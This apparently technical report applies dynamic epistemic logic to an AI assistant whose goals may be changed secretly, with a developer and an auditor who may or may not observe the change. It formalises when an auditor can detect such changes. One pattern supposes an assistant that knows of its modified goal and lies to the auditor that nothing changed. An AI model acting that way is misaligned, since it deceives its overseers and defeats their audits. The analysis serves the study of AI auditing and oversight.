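In pattern 5, the developer and the agent have common knowledge of c and of the auditor's mistake, while the auditor believes that all three agree that nothing has happened. As Baltag and colleagues point out in their chapter, event models do not record who causes an event. Pattern 5 therefore covers both an agent that helped modify itself and one that only learned of the change.

Suppose the auditor asks the assistant whether anything has changed, and the assistant says no. In patterns 3 and 4 the assistant is sincere but mistaken, and in pattern 5 it is lying. The auditor recognises the answer as false only in pattern 4. In patterns 3 and 5 the auditor believes the answer is sincere and true.

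An auditor in pattern 3 or 5 also cannot tell which one it is in. In both models, its only arrow from e leads to n, where all three parties have only a loop. Its beliefs at every level, including those about what the others believe about its own beliefs, are therefore the same in both patterns and the same as if nothing had happened. The agent is in this position in patterns 3 and 4. Either party needs new evidence from outside to detect the change, because examining its own beliefs would reveal nothing unusual.

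### A visible update with hidden contents

Companies often announce an update without saying exactly what it does. For pattern 6 we need a second kind of modification, f, which makes c true and leaves g false. It might make the assistant's answers shorter. Everyone sees that the company has updated the assistant, and only the developer sees that the event was e:

- d: e→e, f→f
- a and u: e→e, e→f, f→e, f→f

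After the announcement, it is common knowledge that c is true. The developer knows that g is true, but the agent and the auditor do not know whether it is. It is also common knowledge that the developer knows whether g is true. The arrows are the same as in pattern 2, with f in place of n, so the change of goal is still a suspected hidden change, although the doubt is now about g rather than c.

De Haan and van de Pol use the same model for a coin toss. Ayla flips a coin and hides the result from Blair, who sees the flip and knows that Ayla has seen the result. Events like this are called semi-private announcements, in which some parties learn which of two statements is true and the rest learn only that the others have found out.

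Outsiders who see an inspection sometimes wonder whether the inspector also changed something. In an example from van Ditmarsch and Kooi, Anne lifts a cup, looks at the coin under it and turns it to tails by sleight of hand. Bill sees her look and thinks she may also have turned the coin. The model has three events, because Anne may have seen heads, seen tails or made sure the coin showed tails. A maintenance session would have a similar structure if everyone knew about it but only the developer knew whether it changed the agent's goals.

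An outsider may be able to use what it already knows to rule out some events. Van Benthem and colleagues describe three players with one card each. Alice shows hers to Bob while Carol looks on without seeing its face. The event model lists all three cards as possibilities for Carol, but she holds one of them herself, so product update leaves her with only two. Similarly, we could add an event in which the company teaches the assistant Dutch, with the precondition that the assistant does not yet speak it. If the auditor knows that the assistant already speaks Dutch, the update rules out this event.

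The seven patterns are small enough to check by hand, but a long series of visible updates with hidden contents may not be. De Haan and van de Pol prove that deciding whether a statement is true after a series of semi-private announcements is PSPACE-hard, even with two agents and three basic facts. That makes it at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes.

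### An auditor who keeps quiet

In pattern 7, the auditor finds out about the modification and tells nobody. Perhaps it was watching the server logs that weekend. The developer thinks that pattern 3 has occurred. We need a new event, s, which changes the assistant just as e does but which the auditor sees. The actual event is s:

- d: s→e, e→e, n→n
- u: s→s, e→n, n→n
- a: s→n, e→n, n→n

The auditor's only arrow from s is a loop, so the auditor knows c, that the assistant has the modified goal. The developer's arrow from s leads to e, where c is also true, so the developer correctly believes c. But the auditor's arrow from e leads to n, so the developer wrongly believes that the auditor thinks nothing has happened. The auditor knows that the developer has this false belief. The agent thinks that all three agree that nothing has happened.

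There must be at least three events. In the actual event, the auditor knows c. The developer must believe that a different event happened, after which c is true but the auditor thinks it is false. The third event, after which c is false, represents what the developer thinks the auditor believes.

The developer knows what the auditor used to believe about the assistant, but thinks the auditor still believes it. In pattern 7, these are exactly the beliefs the auditor had on Friday. Baltag and colleagues make the same point about the child who pretends to be asleep. The two whispering children can work out everything she knew before they whispered, but they think that is still all she knows.

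The case of the pretending child needed four events because she was not sure what she had heard. The case where an auditor only suspects a modification, and the developer thinks the auditor suspects nothing, also needs four. In the fourth event, nothing happens but the auditor is still suspicious.

If we work out the developer's and auditor's knowledge arrows by the same procedure as before, we get the row of three worlds from the start of the report, with s, e and n corresponding to v1, v2 and v3. The developer's arrows connect s and e, and the auditor's connect e and n. That drawing showed only that the developer did not know what the auditor had found. In Pattern 7, the developer also has a definite but wrong opinion about it.

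The auditor can also discover the change after it happens. If it already suspected a change, as in pattern 2, a second event in which it privately learns c gives a similar result. If it was sure that nothing had happened, product update leaves it with no possible worlds when it learns the truth, so we need a method for revising beliefs.

Swapping a and u gives the reverse case, in which the agent has noticed the modification but the developer thinks it has not. If the auditor shares the developer's view, this is a planned test that the agent has seen through, and the developer and the auditor both think they are in pattern 4.

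### If the agent always knows its own goals

In patterns 2, 3, 4 and 7, the agent does not know c, and in pattern 6 it does not know g. All five patterns become impossible if we assume that an agent always knows its own goals. In symbols, the assumption is that two statements are true at every world:

- if g, then K_a g
- if ¬g, then K_a ¬g

The agent's arrows then never connect a world where g is true with one where g is false. After the modification, g is true at the actual world, so the agent knows g. It also knows c, because g was false on Friday and no event in these models makes g true without making c true. This contradicts each of the five patterns. The same contradiction follows if we assume only that the agent has true beliefs about its goals, since it would then believe g and therefore c.

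Only patterns 1 and 5 remain, along with variants in which the agent sees the change and the auditor has some other view of it. Van Eijck's rule requires a party's ranking to change in the same way in any events the party cannot tell apart. This has much the same effect when the goal is a ranking of worlds.

The assumption is standard in interpreted systems, a framework from computer science. Each party has a local state, such as the card it holds, and cannot distinguish two situations in which that state is the same. By definition, then, it knows its own local state. Baltag and colleagues call this a realistic simplification for systems of computer processors or human operators. They add that game theorists and economists implicitly assume the same when they model perfectly rational agents.

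Whether the assumption suits an AI agent depends on what we include in its local state. The local history that Halpern and Moses use may not include a weekend of fine-tuning, because the agent might not have observed it. We could also include the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. If the weights determine whether the agent has the modified goal, then the agent knows g by definition, even if it answers every question about its goals wrongly. That knowledge is little help to an auditor who can only ask questions. Finding out what modified models can report about themselves requires testing them.

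Baltag and colleagues recommend assuming that an opponent knows everything it could possibly know, but they say it is safer to allow for failures of introspection when reasoning about yourself or your allies. An auditor who worries that the assistant is hiding its goal should therefore assume that the assistant knows the goal, while an auditor who relies on the assistant's reports about itself should allow for the possibility that it doesn't.

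### The patterns side by side

The third column lists only the arrows that leave the actual event, which is s in pattern 7 and e in all other patterns. The last column shows whether the pattern is possible if the agent always knows its own goals.

| Pattern | Events | Arrows from the actual event | Beliefs about the change | Beliefs about the others | Possible if a knows its goals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
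| 1. All see it | e | d, a, u: to e | All know c and g | All know that all know | Yes |
| 2. Only d sees it, a and u suspect | e, n | d: to e; a, u: to e and n | d knows c; a and u do not know whether c | All know that d knows whether c | No |
| 3. Only d sees it, a and u suspect nothing | e, n | d: to e; a, u: to n | d knows c; a and u wrongly believe ¬c | d knows that a and u are wrong; a and u believe that all agree with them | No |
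| 4. d and u see it, a suspects nothing | e, n | d, u: to e; a: to n | d and u know c; a wrongly believes ¬c | d and u know that a is wrong; a believes that all agree with it | No |
| 5. d and a see it, u suspects nothing | e, n | d, a: to e; u: to n | d and a know c; u wrongly believes ¬c | d and a know that u is wrong; u believes that all agree with it | Yes |
| 6. All see a change, only d sees which | e, f | d: to e; a, u: to e and f | All know c; only d knows g | All know that d knows whether g | No |
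| 7. u finds out, d thinks u has not | s, e, n | d: to e; u: to s; a: to n | d and u know c; a wrongly believes ¬c | d wrongly believes that u believes ¬c; u knows this | No |

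## When a change becomes common knowledge and when it cannot

In pattern 7, the developer and the auditor both know that the company has modified the assistant, but this is not common knowledge between them. In pattern 6, all three parties have common knowledge of a change that two of them cannot describe. In every pattern, one condition on the arrows determines whether the change becomes common knowledge. This condition follows in a few lines from the rule for product update. The general theory comes from the logic literature, but we work out its application to c and our three parties here.

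### The reachability condition

Van Benthem, van Eijck and Kooi's *Common Knowledge in Update Logics* describes common knowledge after an event in terms of paths. A path starts at the pair of the actual world and the actual event and follows the group's arrows from pair to pair. A statement is common knowledge in the group if it is true at the end of every path, including the path with no steps.

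Let us say that an event sets c if its list of assignments contains c := ⊤. We can assume that an event which does not set c either makes it false or leaves it alone, because van Ditmarsch and Kooi showed that assignments of ⊤ and ⊥ are enough. The condition is then:

Suppose c is false at every world before the event. After the event, c is common knowledge in a group if and only if every world-event pair that the group's arrows reach from the actual pair contains an event that makes c true.

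To prove it, take any pair (v, f) that the arrows reach. If f sets c, then c is true at (v, f), whatever was true at v. If f does not set c, then c is false at (v, f), because f either makes c false or leaves it as it was at v, where it was false. So c is true at (v, f) exactly when f sets c. Common knowledge of c means that c is true at every pair the arrows reach, so the condition follows.

One member's doubt is enough to prevent common knowledge. Suppose the auditor has an arrow from the modifying event e to the null event n. On Friday the auditor considered at least one world v possible, and the null event can happen in any world, so the pair (v, n) is one step away from the actual pair. Since c is false at (v, n), c is not common knowledge, however many other people watched the modification. The probability the auditor assigns to the null event doesn't matter either, because these models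 record only what a party has not ruled out. An auditor who gives the null event one chance in a million has the same arrow as one who thinks it is as likely as not.

Common knowledge can also fail when every member is certain of c. In pattern 7 the developer and the auditor are both certain that the change took place, but the developer wrongly thinks the auditor believes n occurred. In the diagram, the developer's arrow leads to an event from which the auditor's arrow leads to n. This mistake about the auditor prevents common knowledge just as a doubt about the assistant would.

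The arrows between events are enough to analyze the seven patterns, but in other cases the worlds also matter. Suppose the company has announced that it will retrain the assistant on Saturday, and on Friday it is common knowledge that the retraining is certain to go ahead. We can represent this by giving the null event n the precondition that no retraining is due. That precondition fails at every world anyone considers possible, so no pair contains n, and it becomes common knowledge that the change c happened even if nobody watches the servers. If one member of the group thinks the company might call off the retraining, n can happen at some world, and this result no longer holds.

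The assumption that c starts out false everywhere also matters. If the company openly modifies the assistant one weekend and secretly modifies it again the next, c remains common knowledge throughout, because it was already true at every world before the second change. An auditor who cares about the second change needs a new fact, such as "a modification has occurred since the last audit", which is false everywhere when the period begins.

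### The axiom for secret messages

The same result follows from a reduction axiom for common knowledge. Logicians lacked such axioms for some time. In their short paper, van Benthem and colleagues explain that no such axiom can exist, even for public announcements, if the language has only the ordinary common knowledge operator, because that operator covers all paths and the axiom has to describe paths of a particular shape. They solved this by borrowing a notation for paths from a logic of computer programs.

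In *Logics of Communication and Change*, van Benthem and colleagues apply this to secret group messages, such as an email that everyone copied in reads at once while nobody else suspects that it exists. Patterns 3, 4 and 5 have the same structure. Let S be the parties that see the modification and G the group whose common knowledge we want to determine. With the letters changed to fit, and for an event with precondition ⊤, their axiom says that [E, e] C_G ψ is true if and only if both of the following are:

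- [(S ∩ G)*] [E, e] ψ
- [(S ∩ G)* ; (G \ S) ; G*] [E, n] ψ

As before, [E, e] ψ means that ψ will be true after e. S ∩ G is the set of insiders, the members of G who see the modification, and G \ S is the set of outsiders, the members who do not. The star stands for any number of steps, including none, and the semicolon means "and then". The upper line means that ψ must be true after the modification at every world that we can reach on Friday by any number of insiders' steps. The lower line covers every world that we can reach by any number of insiders' steps, then one step by an outsider, then any number of steps by anyone in G. At those worlds, ψ must be true after a weekend in which nothing happens.

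These are the only two kinds of path there are. At e, an insider's only arrow is a loop, so a path stays at e for as long as only insiders take steps. The first outsider to take a step moves the path to n. Everyone has only a loop at n, so the path never returns. (In the original axiom the event is a message, and the path may pass only through worlds where the message is true. A modification that can happen anywhere needs no such test.)

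Now let ψ be c. The modification makes c true everywhere, so the upper line always holds. The null event changes nothing, so the lower line requires c to have been true already on Friday at every world at the end of a path that includes an outsider. But c was false everywhere on Friday, so the lower line can hold only if there are no such paths. If G has an outsider, there is always such a path, because each party's beliefs are consistent and the outsider therefore has at least one arrow to follow. So c becomes common knowledge in G exactly when G has no outsiders, which agrees with the reachability condition.

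If G consists only of insiders, the lower line imposes no condition, and c is true everywhere their arrows lead. Van Benthem and colleagues write common belief in the same notation as [G ; G*], which requires at least one step, and the insiders have that too. In the planned test of pattern 4, the developer and the auditor therefore each believe c, believe that the other believes it, and so on at every level, and the agent's ignorance doesn't change this. Van Benthem and colleagues prefer the term "common belief" here because a secret message turns a model of knowledge into one where somebody is wrong. The insiders are not wrong about anything in pattern 4, so for them we can still call it common knowledge.

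If the outsiders are suspicious rather than merely unaware, they have arrows in both directions between e and n, so a path can cross between the two events any number of times. Van Benthem and colleagues call this case a group message. Its axiom is several times longer, and they present it as one of the simplest cases in which the axiom can't feasibly be worked out by hand. They used a computer to produce the axioms they print. The outcome for c is the same as before. The insiders have common knowledge of the change, and any group that includes an outsider does not.

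### Knowing that, without knowing what

The proof of the reachability condition assumes only one thing about c, that it was false everywhere beforehand. Since g was also false everywhere beforehand, we can apply the condition to c and g separately. In pattern 6, where the company announces an update without describing it, both possible events make c true but only e makes g true, so c is common knowledge and g is not.

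What becomes common knowledge about an update's content depends on which events the parties consider possible. If the only possibilities are that the update made answers shorter, changed the goal or did both, then it is common knowledge that it did at least one of these. If someone thinks the company might have issued a new version number for an unchanged model, only the announcement is common knowledge.

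In another possible case, everyone except the agent knows the content. In one of van Benthem and colleagues' card games, Alice picks up her card and shows it to the other players without looking at it herself. Everyone sees her do this, so it is common knowledge among all the players that the others have seen her card and she has not. The company could create the same situation with the assistant by writing in its instructions that its goals may have been altered in the latest update and that the auditor has the details. If the goal did change, the developer and the auditor would have common knowledge of g, and the agent would know that they knew whether g was true.

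### One more level for each event

All the finite levels of "everyone knows" lie between a change that one party doubts and a change that is common knowledge. For each number k, we can build an event model after which Eᵏ c is true and Eᵏ⁺¹ c is false.

The model is a chain of k + 1 modifying events, e₀ to e_k, followed by the null event n. The actual event is e₀. Every modifying event makes c and g true, and every precondition is ⊤. Each party has a loop at every event, and the developer has no other arrows. Each link between neighboring events is a pair of arrows, one in each direction, for a single party. The link between e_k and n is the auditor's, the one before it is the agent's, and they continue to alternate back to e₀.

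For k = 1, suppose that whenever the company modifies the assistant, it says so in the assistant's instructions and sends the auditor an email, which the auditor's spam filter sometimes catches. In e₀ the company modifies the assistant and the email arrives. In e₁ the company modifies the assistant and the filter catches the email. In n there is no modification and no email. The agent cannot see the auditor's inbox, so it cannot tell e₀ from e₁. An auditor with an empty inbox cannot tell e₁ from n. From Friday's single world, product update gives three worlds, which we can name after their events:

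| World | Is c true? | Agent considers possible | Auditor considers possible | K_a c | K_u c | E c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e₀ | Yes | e₀, e₁ | e₀ | True | True | True |
| e₁ | Yes | e₀, e₁ | e₁, n | True | False | False |
| n | No | n | e₁, n | False | False | False |

The email arrives, so e₀ is the actual state and everyone knows c (E c is true). But the agent considers e₁ possible, and in e₁ not everyone knows c. So at e₀, not everyone knows that everyone knows c (E² c is false).

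If the group is the agent and the auditor, E² c consists of four statements, and three of them are true at e₀. The agent knows that it knows c, the auditor knows that it knows c, and the auditor knows that the agent knows c. But the agent does not know that the auditor knows c, so K_a K_u c is false. If the agent would report the modification only to an auditor who had not heard of it, it does not know whether to report it.

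The same argument works for any k. A path moves along the chain by at most one event per step, so within k steps of e₀ it gets no further than e_k, where c is true, and Eᵏ c holds. The path that moves forward at every step reaches n after k + 1 steps, so Eᵏ⁺¹ c fails. Each link belongs to one party, so only one sequence of parties can take those steps, and exactly one of the 2ᵏ⁺¹ statements that make up Eᵏ⁺¹ c is false. For k = 2, the false statement is K_u K_a K_u c. Adding the developer to the group adds more statements, but none of them are false.

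The links have to alternate between parties. If the agent had two links in a row, it could not tell the first event from the second or the second from the third. In a model of knowledge, it then could not tell the first from the third, and this shortcut would remove a level. For the same reason, the group needs at least two members. A single party that knows c, and knows what it knows, has every level of knowledge at once.

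No smaller model gives the same result from Friday's single world. If Eᵏ c is true and Eᵏ⁺¹ c is false, the shortest path to an event that does not set c has k + 1 steps. A shortest path never repeats an event, so it passes through k + 2 events, the number in the chain. Each extra level requires one more event that the parties cannot fully tell apart from its neighbours, as happens when people confirm unreliable messages to each other. Adding any finite number of these events does not produce common knowledge, because the null event is still at the end of the chain until somebody breaks a link between two events.

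### The sentence the agent cannot know

In the planned test of pattern 4, consider the sentence "the goal was changed and the agent does not know it", or in symbols:

c ∧ ¬K_a c

After the modification the sentence is true. It is also common knowledge between the developer and the auditor, because they have only loops at the actual world. They can discuss it, plan around it and put it in a written report, as long as the agent does not read the report.

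The agent can never know this sentence, because it would have to know both halves. If it knew the first half, K_a c would be true. But it can only know the second half if that half is true, which would make K_a c false. This argument uses no details of the test, so it applies to every agent in every model of knowledge.

Sentences of this form go back to G. E. Moore, who noticed that asserting "p, but I do not believe p" is absurd even though the sentence may well be true. According to *Eventual and Strong Eventual Notions in Public Announcements* (Yamada, 2026), Wittgenstein named the problem Moore's paradox and Hintikka gave it its influential treatment in epistemic logic.

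For belief, the result needs more assumptions. Yamada (2026), in *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, shows that an agent cannot believe "c, and I do not believe c" if its beliefs are consistent and it believes that it has the beliefs it has. Consistency alone is not enough, as Yamada shows with a counterexample of two worlds, each with a single arrow to the other. In our terms, c is true only at the second world. At the first world, the agent believes c because the arrow leads to the second. It also believes that it does not believe c, because the arrow from the second world leads back to the first, where c is false. So it believes the whole sentence but is wrong about its own beliefs.

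Such an agent is fairly plausible, because a language model's account of its beliefs may not match the beliefs that guide what it does. But even this agent cannot believe the sentence when it is true, because anyone who believes the whole sentence also believes c, which makes the second half false. An auditor who hears an assistant sincerely say "my goals were changed and I don't believe they were" can therefore conclude, without any tests, that the sentence is false, but cannot tell from this whether anyone changed the goals.

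Yamada extends the analysis to several agents, and the sentence that one agent cannot believe may be one that another can. One of the examples fits the chain of emails exactly. When e₀ is the actual event, the auditor knows c, and the agent does not know that the auditor knows it:

K_u c ∧ ¬K_a K_u c

This is again a Moore sentence for the agent, with "the auditor knows c" in place of c. The auditor knows it is true, but the agent can never know it. In every chain, the one false statement at level k + 1 produces a sentence of this kind.

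An agent can still know that it is missing something. Yamada points out that an agent can believe "either p is true and I do not know it, or q is true and I do not know it", although it cannot believe either half alone. Suppose the company tells the assistant that the assistant now favours either the company's kettles or its toasters, but not both. The assistant considers both possibilities open, and in each there is a fact about its goals that it does not know. So it knows that such a fact exists, but it cannot know which one it is.

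### Telling the agent

If the developer tells the agent the sentence, the agent learns something, but the sentence becomes false. Take a version of the planned test in which the agent suspects a modification and so considers both (w, e) and (w, n) possible. The developer announces to everyone, "Your goal was changed and you do not know it." This is true at (w, e) but false at (w, n), because c is false there. If everyone trusts the announcement, we delete (w, n), which leaves only (w, e), with a loop for each party. The agent now knows c, so the announced sentence is no longer true.

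Logicians call a sentence successful if, whenever it is true, it stays true after being publicly announced. Most sentences stating plain facts about the assistant are successful, as people usually expect when they share information. In *Moorean Phenomena in Epistemic Logic*, Holliday and Icard call the Moore sentence self-refuting as well as unsuccessful, because it never stays true after its announcement.

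The developer's announcement was true, and the agent understood it. In this example it has the same effect as saying "your goal was changed", since everyone already knew that the agent was in doubt. Afterwards, the agent can also know that c was true on Sunday and that it did not know this on Sunday. It cannot know that c is true and that it does not know this now. A lasting note in the assistant's instructions should therefore include a date, because "you do not know this" is false for any reader who believes the rest of the note.

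Repeating the announcement makes the parties' beliefs inconsistent. Yamada studies announcements that people believe whether or not they are true, and represents them by deleting every arrow to a world where the announcement is false. After the agent accepts the sentence once, it believes c at every world in the model, so the sentence is false at every world. If the parties accept it again, they lose all their arrows, and a party with no arrows has inconsistent beliefs. Yamada proves that for every sentence that always eventually becomes false when announced repeatedly, there is a fixed number of announcements after which all the parties' beliefs are inconsistent.

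An agent that suspects nothing reaches that state the first time, because the announcement rules out the only world it considers possible.

The auditor has to keep track of such conversations too. If the developer privately tells the agent about the change and the auditor does not notice, the auditor still believes that the agent is unaware of it. That belief was common knowledge between the developer and the auditor before the conversation, but it may now be false.

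A similar sentence exists for groups: "c is true, and it is not common knowledge among us that c." Yamada treats sentences of this form as the general version of Moore's. Such a sentence cannot be common knowledge in the group it refers to, because c would then both be and not be common knowledge. Yet every member may know it. In the chain for k = 1, both the agent and the auditor know c when the email arrives, and both can work out that the null event lies somewhere along the arrows. So each of them knows that the change has occurred and that they do not have common knowledge of it. If either said this to the other in the same room, c would become common knowledge and the sentence would become false.

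### The honest developer

Now suppose the company leaves the assistant alone all weekend. A group has common knowledge that nothing has changed (¬c) if and only if no pair that the group's arrows reach contains an event that sets c. One member's uncertainty is again enough to prevent this. If the auditor cannot exclude e, a world where c is true is one step from the actual world.

When n is the actual event in the event model of pattern 2, the developer knows that nothing has changed. The agent and the auditor do not know this. They have the same doubts as if the company had modified the assistant, since their arrows lead from either event to both. In the event model of pattern 3, a quiet weekend leaves everyone with common knowledge that nothing has changed. The company behaves the same way in both cases, but in pattern 3 no one suspects it of modifying the assistant.

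So an honest developer can lose common knowledge without doing anything. On Friday all three parties have common knowledge of ¬c, but on Monday they do not, because the agent's goals could have been changed over the weekend. The loss grows with every weekend the auditor cannot observe, even if nothing happens, because each one doubles the number of possible histories, and c is false in only one of them.

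The developer might want to tell the auditor, "Nothing was changed, and you do not know that." The developer knows this is true, but the auditor can never know it because it is a Moore sentence for the auditor. If the auditor trusted the developer completely, hearing the sentence would let the auditor know that nothing was changed, which would make the second half false.

A company that had secretly modified the assistant might also deny doing so. We can represent the denial by two events that change no facts: a truthful denial, with precondition ¬c, and a lie in the same words, with precondition c. The auditor cannot tell them apart. The truthful denial can happen only at (w, n) and the lie only at (w, e), so product update leaves two worlds. The auditor still has arrows in both directions between them, and so learns nothing about c from the denial. The denial would help only if the auditor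 could rule out the lie, and it could create common knowledge only if the whole group had common knowledge that the auditor could do so.

Something similar happened to Anthropic, although the suspicions concerned the quality of its models, not their goals. In August 2025, a growing number of users reported that its model Claude was giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the problem to three infrastructure bugs and says that the company never lowers quality because of demand or server load. It also says that the early reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Users therefore had at least three possible explanations: a deliberate reduction in quality, an accident, or no change at all.

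They could not settle the matter from past complaints either. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison thought one of these incidents notable because complaints that a model has got worse often turn out to be unfounded. This problem was real. It was caused by a faulty upgrade of the software that runs the model, and it affected some requests for 56.5 hours.

The complaints returned in the spring of 2026. LeadDev reports that Anthropic again said it never degrades its models on purpose, and that it traced the trouble to changes in the product around the model. One was a bug that made the model keep discarding its earlier reasoning. Another was a line in its written instructions that limited how much it could write between steps. The developer in our models always knows what happened, but Anthropic had to investigate to find out. According to InfoQ (2026), it had tested the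 new line for weeks without seeing quality fall, and only broader tests during the investigation revealed a drop of 3%. Until then, even Anthropic could not have ruled out the degradation its users suspected, at least as an accident.

A developer can try to remove the auditor's uncertainty by following a known rule. Willison notes that Anthropic has emphasised in the past that it does not change a released model's weights without changing the version number. An auditor who is sure that the company follows this rule can infer from an unchanged version number that the weights have not changed. The rule would not have helped an auditor detect the line that Anthropic added in April 2026, because that line changed the model's instructions, not its weights.

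## Which knowledge states can be reached if any event is allowed

If we can choose any event, including what each party perceives of it, few limits remain on which knowledge states can be reached. An epistemic state is an epistemic model with one world marked as the actual one. Van Ditmarsch and Kooi prove that a single event can turn almost any finite epistemic state into any other with the same parties and facts. One event could lead from Friday's single world to any of the seven patterns, or to a chain in which the parties have a thousand levels of "everyone knows" but not the next.

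### Using the target as the event model

The construction is easiest to follow when every party considers the actual world possible, and then it has two steps.

In the first step, everyone publicly learns a statement δ that completely describes the starting state. For a finite model, we can choose δ so that it is true at the actual world and false at every world that differs from it in the facts or in what the parties know at any level. Once everyone has learned δ, we can treat the model as a single world with a loop for each party.

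The second step treats the target model's worlds as events. The arrows stay the same, every precondition is ⊤, and each event's postconditions set the facts to their values at the corresponding target world. The starting model has only one world and every event can happen there, so product update gives one new world per event. The resulting model has the target's arrows and facts.

The running example already used the second step. There was one world on Friday, and the weekend's event model had the same shape as the two circles it produced.

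Van Ditmarsch and Kooi combine the steps by using δ, instead of ⊤, as the precondition of every event. This fails if somebody has a false belief about the starting state. In pattern 3, the agent's only arrow from the actual world leads to the world where nothing has happened. No event could happen there because δ is false, so the agent would end up with no arrows. The general construction therefore uses a weaker precondition, "δ₁ or δ₂ or …", with one description for each world in a suitable part of the starting model. Product update then produces several copies of the target with arrows between them, but the extra copies don't change what anyone believes at any level.

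### The two restrictions

A fact is relevant if it is true at some worlds of the two models and false at others. There must be only finitely many relevant facts, because an event has a finite list of postconditions and so cannot reset infinitely many facts. We consider only c and g, so this condition is always met.

The other restriction concerns inconsistent beliefs. The starting model must contain a set of worlds, including the actual one, that meets a condition for every party with an arrow anywhere in the target model: from each world in the set, the party has an arrow to a world in the set. Since every new arrow needs an old one, a party that has lost all its arrows never regains any. Van Ditmarsch and Kooi call such a party "crazy" and consider it reasonable that no event can change its beliefs.

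The restriction also applies to beliefs about others. If the agent's only arrow leads to a world where the auditor has no arrows, the agent thinks the auditor's beliefs are inconsistent. It will still think so after any event, unless its own beliefs become inconsistent too.

### Learning of the change too late

We can apply the theorem to pattern 3, where the company has modified the assistant and neither the agent nor the auditor suspects it. The actual world is w1, and w0 is the world where nothing happened. The target is a single world where c and g are true, with a loop for each party, so that all three have common belief in c.

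The construction gives a single event k, which everyone sees and which sets c and g to true. Every party has an arrow from both worlds, so the precondition holds at both and could be replaced by ⊤. Product update gives (w1, k) and (w0, k), two copies of the one-world target. Since c is true at both, it is now common belief, and even common knowledge, among the three parties.

But k changes nothing in the actual world, where c and g were already true. It makes a difference only at w0, where the agent and the auditor think they are. They believe they are watching the company modify the assistant now, for the first time.

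We can express this belief by adding a fact m, "a modification had occurred by Monday", which is true at w1 and false at w0. If k happens on Wednesday, it does not change m, so afterwards the agent and the auditor still believe that m is false. They are right about the assistant's goal but wrong about how long the assistant has had it. An auditor with this belief would see no reason to recheck Tuesday's kettle recommendations.

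The theorem also supplies an event that sets m to true along with c and g. This would correct the false belief, but in the world the auditor had in mind, an event on Wednesday would change what had happened by Monday. The definitions allow this because they treat m like any other label. If we forbid events from changing m, none can make the agent consistently believe m. The agent's only arrow from w1 leads to w0, so after any event its arrows can lead only to pairs built on w0, and m is false at all of them.

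Some logics describe the past directly. *Logics of Temporal-Epistemic Actions* (2014) uses an operator [Y] for what was true one step earlier, which could replace dated labels such as m. Under its Persistence of Facts axiom, plain facts keep their values, so a modeller would have to give up that axiom to describe a change of goals.

### What events can do without changing facts

The example with m is a case of a general result. *Refinement Modal Logic* (2012) states that events which change no facts can turn a finite model into any of its refinements and nothing else. In a refinement, every new world corresponds to an old one with the same facts, and every new arrow corresponds to an old arrow between the matching worlds, but old arrows may disappear.

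Suspicion therefore still matters after the weekend. In pattern 2, a trusted public announcement is enough to make c common knowledge, because it only has to delete arrows. In pattern 3, the agent and the auditor have no arrow to a world where c is true, so no message can give them a consistent belief in c if messages change no facts and product update is the only rule.

### Why the limits on common knowledge remain

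The theorem is consistent with the reachability condition. If we start on Friday and want c to be common knowledge, the construction returns pattern 1, which meets the condition because everyone sees the modification.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable event model exists, but the company may be unable to bring about the event it describes. If the company retrains the assistant on a server that the auditor cannot inspect, the model must include the auditor's arrow to the null event, because the auditor cannot rule out that nothing happened. Deleting the arrow would describe a different situation, in which the auditor can rule this out. The limits on common knowledge of the change therefore come from who observes the event, not from the formalism.

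The theorem covers only statements that are true in some epistemic state. There is no state in which the agent knows a Moore sentence such as "my goal was changed and I do not know it", so no event can give the agent this knowledge, however much the parties observe.

### Strong, weak and in need of rules

Van Ditmarsch and Kooi call their result both strong and weak. It is strong because any consistent description of facts and beliefs can be made true, whatever the parties believed before, as long as their beliefs were consistent. It is weak because the present state then doesn't limit what may happen next or show what happened before. An auditor who knew exactly what everyone believes on Monday could infer nothing from that alone about what happened over the weekend. *To Be Announced* (2020), a survey of logics for reasoning about whether a suitable event exists, calls unrestricted factual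 change "rather absurd".

Van Ditmarsch and Kooi point out that protocols, the rules for which sequences of events may occur, limit the amount of change. The legal moves of a game are an example. In *Merging Frameworks for Interaction* (2008), van Benthem, Gerbrandy and colleagues add protocols to epistemic models. They call what the parties know about the protocols "procedural information" and separate it from facts and from knowledge about others.

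The rule about version numbers is a simple protocol. It allows the company to modify the assistant's weights and issue a new number, to issue a new number without modifying the weights, or to do nothing. It forbids modifying the weights under the old number, so an auditor who trusts the rule can infer from an unchanged number that the weights haven't changed. If the auditor thinks the company might break the rule, the model must include the forbidden event again, and the auditor can no longer make that inference.

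Even with protocols, there are limits on what the parties can learn. *Merging frameworks for interaction* characterises the histories that event models with protocols can generate, and one of its conditions is No Miracles. Roughly, if a party cannot tell two histories apart, events that look the same to it will not help it do so. An auditor who is unsure what happened in March, for example, will not find out from later weekends that look the same in either case.

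Which knowledge states can be reached also depends on who can carry out each event. *Cooperative Epistemic Multi-Agent Planning for Implicit Coordination* (Engesser, Bolander and colleagues, 2017) starts from a fixed stock of actions and assigns each one to a single agent. In its example, Anne leaves her key under the doormat so that Bob can borrow her apartment. If Bob tries to take the key, he succeeds, and it is then common knowledge that he has it. But Bob does not know the key is there, so Anne cannot expect him to look, and her plan has to include a phone call to tell him. A developer that relies on the auditor to discover and confirm a change has the same problem, because an auditor who suspects nothing has no reason to test for one.

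### Finding the event automatically

A computer can search for an event that achieves a given goal, such as "the auditor knows whether c". This task is called update synthesis. *To Be Announced* distinguishes two versions. In local synthesis, the task is to find an event that achieves the goal in one given state. In global synthesis, it is to find one solution that works in every state where some event would achieve the goal.

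If events may change facts freely, the theorem already settles the local question, since almost any consistent goal is achievable and the construction gives an event that achieves it. Synthesis is more informative when facts stay fixed. *Arrow Update Synthesis* reports that Hales proved global synthesis possible for event models. The result was surprising because some refinements require an infinite event model. But a goal is a finite statement, and a finite event model is enough to make it true.

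*A composable language for action models* (2014) gives a method for building the event from the parts of the goal. For a goal of the form "ψ or χ", the method builds a solution for each half and allows a choice between them. If the goal is "the auditor knows c or the auditor knows ¬c", the auditor learns that c is true in one event and that c is false in the other, and each event can happen only in states where what the auditor learns is true. A single public announcement cannot do this, because it would have to be "c" in some states and "¬c" in others.

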